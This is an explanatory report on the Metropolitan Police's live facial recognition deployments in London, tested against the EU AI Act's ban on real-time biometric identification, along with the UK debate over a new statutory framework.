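# Metropolitan Police live facial recognition and the EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification

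## How the Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares people's faces, as they pass a camera, with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, leads its use in Britain. Officers set up cameras in shopping streets and near stations, and stop people the software picks out. The European Union's AI Act prohibits police from doing this except for a few serious purposes and under strict conditions. The Act does not bind the United Kingdom, which has no statute written for facial recognition, but British campaigners, academics and officials have used the European rules as a benchmark when arguing about what a British statute should contain. How far the Met's practice departs from those rules depends on details such as who is on the watchlist and who approved it.

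### From watchlist to deletion

Officers compile the watchlist before each deployment. It held about 17,000 people in May 2026, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Most of the pictures on it are custody images, the photographs police take of people they have arrested. Stills from CCTV are not accurate enough to use. Using the Met's own logs, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) reports in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* that watchlists in 2025 held between 14,919 and 16,883 names, with almost the same number wherever in London the deployment took place. The Met therefore seems to use one London-wide list rather than drawing one up for a particular street on a particular day.

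Most of the people on the watchlist are probably wanted by a court or by the Met. Police may also list missing people, and people living under court-imposed restrictions, whom nobody is trying to arrest unless they have broken the terms. To show why police want that last group included, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, told Reuters that the cameras had picked out a convicted paedophile who was walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl and who is now back in prison.

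A senior officer, of superintendent rank or above, must approve a deployment. No judge or outside body takes part in the decision.

The College of Policing, which writes national guidance for forces in England and Wales, tells them to announce a deployment in advance on their websites and social media, unless a critical threat leaves no time. Liberty complains that in practice this means a social media post on the morning of the deployment, which few people see and may well appear after the cameras have started. Most people will learn of the deployment only if they notice the temporary signs on the pavement.

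When someone walks into view, the software finds their face in the video and turns it into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. It then compares this template with the template of every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The system alerts officers only if a score is above the match threshold.

The threshold has to be strict because each operation involves so many comparisons. In the Met's Croydon pilot (discussed below), an average operation scanned just under 20,000 passers-by. Comparing each of them with a list of 16,000 people would mean about 300 million comparisons in a few hours. Even an error rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about 300 false alerts, in which the passer-by is not the person on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more of the people the police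 are looking for.

An alert means only that two faces may match. An officer compares the images and decides whether to approach the person. Reuters journalists watched a deployment in Victoria, central London, on a Monday in May 2026. Within an hour of their arrival, the system alerted an officer in the control van, and colleagues nearby stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later explained that he was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Half an hour later, after a second alert, two officers handcuffed another man and took him into custody. Police made six arrests that day across the Victoria deployment and a simultaneous one in Tottenham, for offences including threats to kill, breach of a court order and possession of a lock knife.

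Officers who check the Met's facial recognition alerts have discovered most of the false ones only after stopping the person. The Met counted ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, out of more than three million faces, and eight of the ten people were black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Nobody was taken to a police station because of a false alert.

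If there is no match, the system deletes the image immediately, as the Home Office (2025) explains in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Chiswick calls the comparison "a very, very fleeting engagement of two biometric templates". The passer-by has still gone through a brief identity check, which is what campaigners object to.

### The other two kinds of police face search

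News coverage often confuses LFR with two other uses of the same technology. One is retrospective facial recognition, in which an investigator searches custody images after the event for a match to a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV or a mobile phone. The Home Office counts over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database alone, and credits the method with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. Liberty objects that the database still contains millions of unlawfully held images of people who were never charged.

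Operator-initiated facial recognition is newer. An officer photographs someone with a phone app, which searches custody images on the spot to identify them. At the end of 2025 only two British forces were using it. In November 2026 the Met gave the app to 100 officers for a trial that will last six months according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-matching software, the app searches about one million custody photographs, and officers must explain why they are taking the picture but do not need the person's consent. Big Brother Watch (2026), the civil liberties group that has campaigned hardest against the Met's cameras, objects mainly to the lack of consent.

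The phone app and the LFR street cameras both work in real time. An officer uses the app to check one person they have already picked out, while LFR checks everybody who walks past and involves an officer's judgement only after an alert.

### From occasional trials to several deployments a week

The Met first used LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, according to an investigation of police use by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator (ICO, 2019). Trials followed, and operational use began in 2020. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) starts from that point. It is a critical history by a Green Party member of the London Assembly who has kept a personal tally of the deployments.

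In 2025 the Met decided to increase LFR deployments to as many as ten a week. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than two thirds of the 1,400-plus arrests the Met had credited to LFR by then. By May 2026 the force was citing about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024. If the two totals count the same thing, arrests had risen from about 80 a month to roughly 140.

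Over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, and the Met's announcements focus on suspects in cases of rape, strangulation and robbery. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met. Courts can issue warrants for people who miss hearings on minor charges as well as serious ones, so the offences of the largest group are the hardest to determine from the statistics. This makes it difficult to compare the Met's practice with the EU's rules, under which much depends on the seriousness of the offence.

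The latest yearly count is for 2025. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* found that the Met had scanned more than 3.5 million faces by early December and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces. A person who passes the same van twice is presumably counted twice. More than a million of the scans took place in the borough of Westminster, over 34 deployments, according to *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* (Campbell-Lange, 2026).

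The Met finds three people it wants for every 10,000 it checks, or one in about 3,300. A police officer on a street corner comparing passers-by with 16,000 photographs would find nobody. Whether three in 10,000 is a good yield depends on what one thinks the other 9,997 people lose by being checked.

In May 2026 the Met used LFR at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march in central London. The force told Reuters that it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending, and that it had placed the cameras at approach points rather than on the route. Cameras there could still scan people on their way to join the march. Big Brother Watch responded that biometric identity checks could not become a precondition for free speech.

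### Fixed cameras in Croydon and the West End

Until late 2025, the Met normally ran LFR from a van with cameras on it and computers inside. From October 2025 to March 2026, it tried mounting cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, and monitoring them remotely, with officers on the ground to make the stops. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. That is just under four arrests per 10,000 people, slightly higher than the average for London as a whole.

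The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21 per cent. The fall in crime is harder to connect with the cameras than the arrests are. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the 173 arrests came from 24 operations. At one arrest every 35 minutes, that makes about 100 hours of scanning in six months, or a little over two per cent of the time. Removing 173 wanted people from one town centre may have had an effect of this size, or the cameras may have deterred others. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects from whatever else changed in Croydon over the year, including any wider fall in crime.

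In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install fixed live facial recognition (LFR) cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, considered this a bigger step than any the Met had taken with LFR before, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. The Met had already used LFR in the area in January, at Oxford Circus, Leicester Square and other crime hotspots. The head of New West End Company, which represents firms in the district, welcomed the plan in ADS's *Met to introduce LFR across London's West End*. In August London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also proposed permanent cameras on Oxford Street as part of the plan to pedestrianise it, according to national newspaper reports collected in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026).

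Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) described a plan for the West End in which permanently mounted cameras scan only during deployments, with officers present. The police would not need a van for these deployments, which removes one practical limit on how often they can scan. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, gave December 2026 as the starting date for Oxford Street. As of 5 December, there was no public report that the cameras there were running.

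### The law the Met relies on

No Act of Parliament sets out when police in England and Wales may scan the faces of a crowd. The Met relies on its general common law powers to prevent and detect crime, which judges have recognised without any statute granting them. Several general statutes limit how the force may use those powers. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with private life to have a proper basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. The Data Protection Act 2018 governs the handling of biometric data, including face templates. The Equality Act 2010 requires the police, like other public bodies, to consider whether their actions discriminate. The Met cites the same three Acts at the start of its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for retrospective searches. The College of Policing's guidance and the Met's own policy rank below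 these statutes.

The Home Office calls the legal framework for live facial recognition a patchwork. It gives the example of a Croydon resident, who would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's detailed policy, legal documents and impact assessments to understand the basis for its use on the local high street. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when police may take, keep and use DNA and fingerprints, but the rules on facial images leave more to police discretion and come with no specific statutory oversight. Ministers maintain that the present framework is lawful, but concede that it does not give police "sufficient confidence to use it at significantly greater scale", and they intend to replace it.

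The leading case was brought against South Wales Police, not the Met. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident represented by Liberty, challenged the force after its cameras had scanned the city's streets. Liberty calls it the first legal challenge of its kind in the world. Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in 2020, where the judges found that the force had breached privacy rights, data protection law and equality law. The force had breached privacy rights because its policies left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. Its data protection assessment was deficient as a result, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

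The court required tighter rules on who could be on a watchlist and where LFR could be used, and police bodies could write those rules themselves. It did not hold that LFR needs an Act of Parliament, and it rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. The College of Policing has since set out rules in its guidance, and individual forces have done so in their policies. Liberty considers the result "at the very best insufficient". In April 2026 a High Court judge viewed the Met's policy more favourably, in a judgment that the claimants plan to appeal. For now, the limits on who may be on a London watchlist and where the Met may put its cameras are mostly in documents that the police wrote and can revise.

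## What the EU AI Act forbids and what it allows

The European Union sets the corresponding limits in legislation, which police forces cannot change. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions. The term most obviously covers LFR, but it also includes recognising people by their voice or the way they walk. Article 5(2) to (7) sets the conditions police must meet before they can use an exception.

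Several phrases in Article 5 can be read narrowly or broadly. The fullest guide to them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which includes many worked examples, some very close to what the Met does. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

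### From proposal to law

The ban had exceptions from the start. The European Commission's original proposal covered only certain real-time systems, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic account of the article. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a full ban. By November it was considering limited police uses in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalty provisions since 2 August 2025.

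The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the text on real-time identification. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. It also postpones the Act's main rules for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules apply to police facial recognition in addition to Article 5, and the delay greatly affects retrospective searches, with little effect on live cameras.

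### What counts as real-time remote identification

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits only the use of these systems. A company may sell one, and police may install cameras capable of running it. Installing the fixed cameras planned for London's West End would not in itself breach Article 5.

Identification is remote if a system compares people's features with a reference database without their active participation, typically from a distance. The European Commission considers that telling people about the camera does not make them active participants. They would have to step up to it consciously, like a passenger who uses their face as a metro ticket. The Met's pavement signs therefore do not stop its identification from being remote.

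A system works in real time if it captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people without significant delay. The Act does not define "significant", but it counts short delays as real time so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before searching. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place. Screening people as they enter a concert is real-time identification, while searching the footage afterwards for someone who caused an incident is not. An officer who secretly photographs a person with a phone and searches a database on the spot may also fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. The Met's new phone app does much the same thing openly, and the guidelines do not settle whether the ban would cover that.

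A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if it is privately owned or requires a ticket. The definition covers streets, shops, stations and stadiums, but not prisons, border checkpoints or workplaces with controlled entry.

Law enforcement means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, or carrying out sentences, whether the police do it or someone else does it on their behalf. The ban does not cover a shopping centre that uses LFR to look for shoplifters, unless the police have entrusted it with the task. Private operators must still comply with data protection law, and the European Commission gives the example of a Dutch supermarket that was not allowed to use LFR against shoplifters.

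### The three permitted purposes

Police may use real-time identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes.

Police may use real-time facial recognition to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. For example, if someone has kidnapped a child and is probably travelling with them by car, police could set up cameras in a defined area for a defined time. Missing adults are a harder case, because adults have a right to disappear. If a vulnerable person goes missing but nobody suspects a crime, the search may not count as law enforcement, in which case general data protection law governs it.

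Police may also use live facial recognition to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The European Commission takes "specific" to exclude general dangers and "substantial" to mean a risk of serious bodily injury. Its example is a case in which police know that a former student is about to attack a university, and with what weapons. A terrorist threat does not have to be imminent, but it must be a genuine and foreseeable threat of an actual attack, so a government could not keep the cameras on simply because the national threat level was high.

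The remaining purpose, and the one closest to the Met's daily work, is finding people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. The offence must be listed in Annex II of the Act, and the longest sentence a court in the country concerned could impose for it must be at least four years.

Annex II has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, human trafficking, sexual exploitation of children, organised or armed robbery, and trafficking in drugs or weapons. It also covers sabotage, environmental crime and illegal trade in human organs. It omits burglary, theft and fraud, as well as most sexual offences other than rape and those against children. Among the Met's arrests for violence against women and girls, those for rape or grievous injury would meet the offence test, but those for stalking would not.

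The European Commission applies the list strictly. In one of its examples, police have witness descriptions of a burglar who has broken into several houses in one neighbourhood, and they run LFR only there and only for a weekend. The operation is still unlawful because burglary is not in Annex II.

### The conditions for each use

Each member state decides whether to let its police use any of the exceptions, and must pass a law to do so. Without such a law, the ban is total. The law must specify which purposes and offences it covers and how police apply for permission. It may be stricter than the Act but not looser, and the government must send it to the European Commission within 30 days of adoption.

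Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The wording is a little misleading, because police do not always need to know who that individual is. If they have information that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, they may load pictures of the group's members and look for any who turn up. But according to the European Commission, they do need a reason to believe that the particular people they are looking for are involved in one of the permitted scenarios.

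Police must weigh the harm they expect without the system against its effects on everyone it scans, and consider whether a less intrusive method would do. They must also limit the operation in time, place and persons. The area should normally be smaller than a whole city, and police must have some indication that the event in question will happen there.

Before using real-time identification, the force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is broader than the data protection assessments police already write. It covers, among other things, where the watchlist pictures come from, how often the force expects to use the system, who will be in the area, how accurate the software is, how officers will check its output and how people can complain. Article 27, which sets out the contents of the assessment, is among the rules the EU has postponed to December 2027. The European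 Commission advised police using real-time identification to follow Article 27 anyway when it expected the gap to last only until August 2026, and that advice presumably holds for the longer gap. The force must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. A police force does not need authorisation to install cameras at a main station, but it does each time it wants to switch on real-time identification. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results, along with any watchlist they built only for that search.

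Even with an authorisation, police may not arrest someone, or take any other decision that has adverse legal effects on them, solely because the software reported a match. The high-risk rules will also require two trained people to confirm each identification separately, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate.

Afterwards, the force must notify its national data protection authority and market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the AI Act in that country). Those authorities report every year to the European Commission, which publishes annual EU-wide figures without sensitive operational details.

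### Lighter rules for recorded footage

The Act does not prohibit police from searching recorded footage. Under Article 26(10) (European Commission, *Article 26*), police who use retrospective facial recognition in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The search can relate to any criminal offence. A court or an administrative authority can give the authorisation. The administrative authority's decisions must be open to review by a court, but Article 26(10), unlike Article 5, does not expressly require the authority to be independent.

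Under Article 26(10), police need no authorisation for a retrospective facial recognition search when they use it to identify a potential suspect for the first time. Investigators usually search custody images for this purpose, so most of the searches that British police run on their national database would probably not need authorisation.

Even these rules are not yet in force. The EU has postponed Article 26, along with other provisions, to December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into line. Until then, the limits come from data protection and human rights law. The European Commission gives the example of police searching CCTV footage to identify the organiser of an unannounced protest, which the AI Act does not prohibit. But in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), on which the example is based, the European Court of Human Rights found that using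 facial recognition in this way, live or retrospectively, was disproportionate. Unlike the AI Act, that court's jurisdiction extends to the United Kingdom.

### A London high street under the Act

The AI Act does not bind British police, so testing a London deployment against it is a thought experiment. Suppose a force in an EU country did as the Met does and, with a police superintendent's approval, set up cameras on a high street for an afternoon and loaded a watchlist of about 16,900 people wanted for a mixture of offences.

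The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition clearly fits the terms of the ban, because the street is public, passers-by do nothing except walk past, the system compares their faces with a watchlist in seconds, and the police want to make arrests.

Under the Act, the operation is unlawful if the country has no enabling law. Britain has no equivalent law. A parliament could pass an enabling law, but it could not authorise this operation, because Article 5 also limits what such a law may allow.

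Some people on the Met's watchlist, such as rape suspects, would qualify, but others would not, including burglars, people who missed a court hearing on a minor charge, and people under court-imposed restrictions whom nobody is trying to arrest. None of the offences reported after the Met's Victoria and Tottenham deployments, not even threats to kill, is in Annex II.

The European Commission discusses a very similar case, in which police park a van with facial recognition cameras outside a stadium during a European Championship match. Their watchlist includes suspects in crimes ranging from serious offences to fraud and burglary, people of interest to intelligence officers, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. This use is prohibited because the list is not specific enough and has no connection with the match, even though police could lawfully search for some of the people on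 it.

The force probably could not solve this by removing everyone whose offence is not in Annex II. In another of the Commission's examples, police place cameras at the entrances to a city festival to find people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is in Annex II, but police still may not use LFR "in the hope of finding wanted criminals and taking them off the streets". They would need reason to believe that a particular wanted person will be at the festival.

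The requirement that a person be "specifically targeted" conflicts with the Met's way of working more fundamentally than the list of offences does. Officers in London do not know who will walk past the van, and they make arrests because they scan many people against a large watchlist. A government that wanted to allow this could argue that everyone on the watchlist is "specifically targeted", since an officer had a reason for adding each of them. The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with that argument, but only the Court of Justice could make a binding ruling against it.

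The operation comes closer to meeting the limits on time and place, because it lasts a few hours and covers one street. But police need concrete information to justify their choice of street, and a high crime rate is not enough. The European Commission does not consider general security and crime prevention sufficient reasons to scan a street.

The superintendent's approval does not count as authorisation under the Act. In a case about a different police power, the Court of Justice held that even a public prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent enough to approve its use, and an officer of the force that wants to use the cameras is less independent than that prosecutor.

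The remaining conditions would be easier to meet. Met officers already check each alert before acting on it. The force also writes impact assessments and keeps deployment logs, which it could adapt for the required rights assessment and notifications. The operation would still be unlawful under the Act if the watchlist, the lack of a specific target and the superintendent's approval stayed the same.

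### One suspect on one evening

In a different hypothetical case, police in a member state have strong evidence that a named person took part in a terrorist offence, and an informant reports that the suspect will be in a certain district that evening. The country has an enabling law that covers terrorism. Police ask a judge for permission to run LFR at the district's stations and on its main streets from 6pm to midnight, with only the suspect's photograph on the watchlist.

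Terrorism is in Annex II, and the example assumes that the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The operation has a specific target, a reason to expect that person in that place, and a limit on the hours. The judge would still have to find the cameras necessary, and might refuse if plain-clothes officers could find the suspect just as well. The Act would allow the operation if the judge agreed and the force had completed its rights assessment and registered the system. If the informant had called at ten to six, police could have switched the cameras on first and applied to the judge within 24 hours.

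The permission would cover only that search. Officers could not add the other 16,900 names just because the cameras were already running. If the suspect had not appeared by midnight, they would need an extension to continue.

The Met's use of LFR at a protest in May 2026 was closer to this second case than its high-street deployments are, because the force cited intelligence about a possible threat. Whether the deployment would have met the Act's test depends on how specific and imminent the threat was, and on whether officers loaded only pictures of people connected with it. The Met would also have needed a judge's permission and an enabling law.

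In the terrorism example, the cameras still scan everyone who walks through the district. But for the same crowd, a one-picture watchlist would produce about one 16,900th as many comparisons, and expected false alerts, as the Met's list. The other passers-by go through the same brief identity check as on a London high street, but police could carry out such checks only when they had a case like this one to put before a judge.

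## How British and European commentators use the comparison

People in Britain argue about the AI Act because their government is preparing a law on police facial recognition. For years the Home Office maintained that a "comprehensive" framework already existed, as Computer Weekly reported. Three inquiries by a House of Lords committee called for regulation, as did two former biometrics commissioners and the barrister Matthew Ryder, who led an independent legal review. The Home Office eventually consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and campaigners and academics argued in their replies over whether Britain should copy the EU.

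### A promised law without a text

In May 2026 the government promised a dedicated legal framework in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session. Liberty welcomed the commitment but said safeguards should have come before the cameras. In June a group of digital rights organisations wrote to the Home Office with what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Reports of a delay followed in July.

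The Home Office published its response to the consultation on 4 November. It intends to give police specific powers and obligations in statute, extend the law to other public bodies, and set up an independent oversight body to take over the work of the existing ones. Its accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that if a force broke the rules, the new body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. Ministers would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with that body. The law would also require facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office takes to mean that police use it only where they believe wanted people could be present.

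The effect of this last requirement would depend on its wording. The European Commission expects police to have reason to believe that a particular wanted person will be at the place they scan. If the British test is only that some wanted people could be there, the Met could meet it on almost any busy street, because many of the people on its long watchlist presumably live in London. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has said she would not expect police to use the technology over an outstanding parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. That leaves open whether they could use it for the many offences that are more serious than that but not listed in Annex II.

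In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans but listed several questions they leave open, including what necessity and proportionality will mean in practice and which rules will be in the statute rather than the code. Webster expects the provisions to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not laid before Parliament when the statement appeared on 17 November. The bill had still not appeared in early December. On 25 November, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into whether police technologies, including LFR, deliver the benefits that forces expect.

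### Following the EU

Liberty wants a law modelled on the AI Act that would let police use LFR only for a closed list of serious purposes and require an independent authority to approve every use. Its argument starts from human rights law, which requires the state to show that an interference with privacy is necessary. Liberty argues that even if LFR is useful for catching people, that doesn't make it necessary. It points out that the European Court of Human Rights, in *Glukhin v Russia*, required the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. Searching for people wanted for very minor offences would fall far short of that standard.

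In support of requiring a judge's approval for LFR, Liberty argues that British law already requires something similar for other intrusive methods. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive warrants need the approval of both a government minister and a Judicial Commissioner, who must consider whether the authorities could reasonably get the same result in another way. Police might reply that they cannot go to a judge for each of the Met's ten LFR deployments a week, but most of those deployments would fall outside Liberty's list of purposes, so there would probably be far fewer applications.

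Liberty also wants police to draw up a separate watchlist for each deployment, containing only people they can reasonably expect to be there. This requirement resembles the Home Office's "intelligence led" test but applies to everyone on the list, whereas the Home Office's wording could be satisfied if a few of them might turn up. Liberty would allow children on a watchlist only for safeguarding reasons or where there is a serious risk of harm. Its investigative journalism unit found in December 2025 that police had put hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on watchlists.

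Liberty would go further than the EU in some respects. The Act doesn't rule out scanning protests, so police with a judge's approval could scan a march for a terrorism suspect. Liberty opposes any use of live facial recognition at protests. People who join a march reveal their politics, often in opposition to whoever is in power, and Liberty thinks they can legitimately expect to stay anonymous unless they give police grounds to arrest them. It cites United Nations guidance from 2024 that tells police not to identify people remotely before, during or after a protest. A ban at protests would have prevented the Met's deployment in May 2026, however good the intelligence behind it was. A real drawback is that it would also prevent police from using the cameras to find a known attacker in the crowd.

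Liberty's proposal for retrospective searches is also stricter than the Act. It would limit them to "qualifying offences", a category in British law that already governs when police may keep DNA and fingerprints. The Act lets police search recorded footage for a suspect in any crime.

Big Brother Watch (2026) would prefer a complete ban on LFR and treats the AI Act as the minimum it could accept. It wants Parliament to name the crimes for which police may use the cameras. If the law instead covered any crime with a long enough sentence, a future government could expand the use of LFR by increasing sentences for other crimes. The Act's closed list of offences avoids this problem. The Met's own policy defines a serious crime as any recordable offence for which an adult can go to prison for a year or more, so ordinary theft, which has a maximum sentence of seven years, qualifies.

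Big Brother Watch is not entirely consistent about this. Shortly after calling the Act a floor, it proposes qualifying offences as the threshold for both live and retrospective searches. Those offences include burglary, which is not listed in Annex II. This may be a drafting slip, since elsewhere the group asks for much tighter limits on LFR than on other searches. But a law that followed the wording would be looser than the EU's on burglary, one of the most common reasons for wanting to find someone.

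Copying the Act would also leave shops uncovered, because the EU relies on data protection law to restrict private facial recognition. Big Brother Watch thinks this works better in the EU than it would in Britain. The Spanish regulator fined a supermarket chain €2.52 million for using the technology unlawfully. In Britain, the ICO found in 2023 that Facewatch, a company that supplies LFR to retailers, had breached data protection law, but it took no regulatory action beyond giving advice. Big Brother Watch therefore wants the new statute to ban private use explicitly. The government has so far promised a separate code for businesses.

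Big Brother Watch also argues that Britain is an outlier, writing that the UK "stands alone among other liberal democracies" in allowing widespread facial recognition without controls. This is roughly right for live cameras when the comparison is with the EU, where no member state could lawfully run deployments like the Met's. It is too strong as a claim about all democracies and every kind of facial recognition. The same submission describes American immigration agents using the technology on people going about their daily lives, and British police do have some controls, though loose ones. Being an outlier also does not show that a country is wrong. It may simply have gone first, which is roughly how some defenders of the Met see it.

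### London as the better guide

Asress Gikay, who lectures on AI and law at Brunel University of London, urged the EU in 2023 to learn from Britain. He returns to the theme in *Policing Facial Recognition* (2025), arguing that EU countries are starting to apply the Act before they have properly tested the technology's accuracy and legal limits, while the Met has had years to learn how to manage the risks.

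Gikay objects to bans and moratoria mainly because they prevent police from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) gives as examples the Met's arrests and two independent audits of how fairly the software treats different groups. The objection has some merit, because the Croydon figures would not exist if the government had accepted a House of Commons committee's 2019 recommendation for an immediate moratorium on LFR.

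It is less clear how much of London's evidence would help a police force in the EU. The Met has learned where to set the match threshold and how officers should check an alert, and those lessons should carry over. But its arrest figures come from scanning large crowds against a watchlist of thousands, which the Act does not allow, so they give little indication of how often police would find one named suspect at a few stations on a particular evening. Gikay's argument is also mainly about complete bans, and the EU has not adopted one. A country with an enabling law could still gather evidence, although slowly and from unusual cases.

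Gikay expects people to get used to police facial recognition, as they did to CCTV. When Transport for London advertised cameras on its buses in 2002 with a poster of floating eyes, the head of Privacy International called it "acutely disturbing". Gikay notes that two decades later, most people accept CCTV as a way to solve crimes. The prediction about public opinion is reasonable, but public acceptance would not show that facial recognition is harmless. Unlike ordinary CCTV, it compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

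Gikay also criticises the complaint that passers-by have not consented. Campaigners point out that a pavement sign gives people no real chance to refuse. He says this misunderstands "policing by consent", the British principle that police depend on the support of the public as a whole. Police do not ask each pedestrian to agree to a patrol, and if they needed everyone's consent to film them, most public CCTV would have to go. This is a good answer to the claim that LFR needs individual consent, but it does not settle whether the public as a whole has consented, or what it has consented to.

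Gikay also uses the AI Act to defend the Met. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero, and Gikay thinks the Met's testing for racial bias would probably meet that standard. Even if it did, Article 5 would still ban the deployment, however accurate the cameras are.

Gikay still wants reform, and proposes a statute with general principles and safeguards, more detailed rules in regulations and codes, and an independent body that sets standards and handles complaints. Certain categories of offence could not justify a deployment, minor offences would not be enough on their own, and some deployments would need independent approval. Liberty could probably support much of this, but it disagrees with Gikay about the default. Liberty would prohibit LFR unless the law allows a particular use, while Gikay would allow it unless the risks are out of proportion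 to the benefits. Gikay also wants to spare Parliament from legislating every time the technology changes, while Big Brother Watch wants any expansion to go through Parliament.

The government's plan for a statute, a code of practice and a regulator looks more like Gikay's than Liberty's. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Her department defends the technology mainly by pointing to the people it has helped police find, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap in Croydon. The Met makes the same argument, and considers the check on everyone else too brief to be much of an intrusion. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, adds that a police officer still makes the final decision.

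The comparison with DNA can support either side, because DNA matching is very useful to police and Parliament has set detailed rules for when they may take samples and how long they may keep them. Liberty and Big Brother Watch both draw on those rules.

The Home Office also credits facial recognition with helping police to monitor registered sex offenders. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used it to stop 86 of them and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules of the register. The other 79 were presumably complying, but the Home Office still sees a benefit in checking on dozens of potentially dangerous people in a huge crowd. Under the AI Act, police could not put someone on a watchlist solely for being on the register.

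The Home Office's announcement does not mention the EU. It also does not mention a list of offences or outside approval before a deployment, the two parts of the Act that Liberty most wants Britain to copy.

### Why some campaigners would not copy the Act

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties across Europe, advised the Home Office against using the AI Act as a model. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* describes the Act's safeguards as "at best vague and at worst circumventable in a myriad of situations". Statewatch argues that LFR reverses the presumption of innocence by treating everyone who walks past as a possible suspect. It believes no rules could fix this, so it wants Britain to ban live use.

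Some of the Act's wording supports the complaint about vagueness, above all the undefined "significant" delay that separates live from retrospective searches. A force could get around the ban by waiting until a demonstration was over to identify who had attended, though human rights law might still prevent this.

A country bound by the Act can also still legislate for the kind of surveillance that the Act is supposed to prevent. Hungary has passed a law that lets police use LFR to identify people at LGBTQ+ events, which Big Brother Watch regards as a breach of Article 5. This is more an argument for stronger enforcement of the ban than for different wording.

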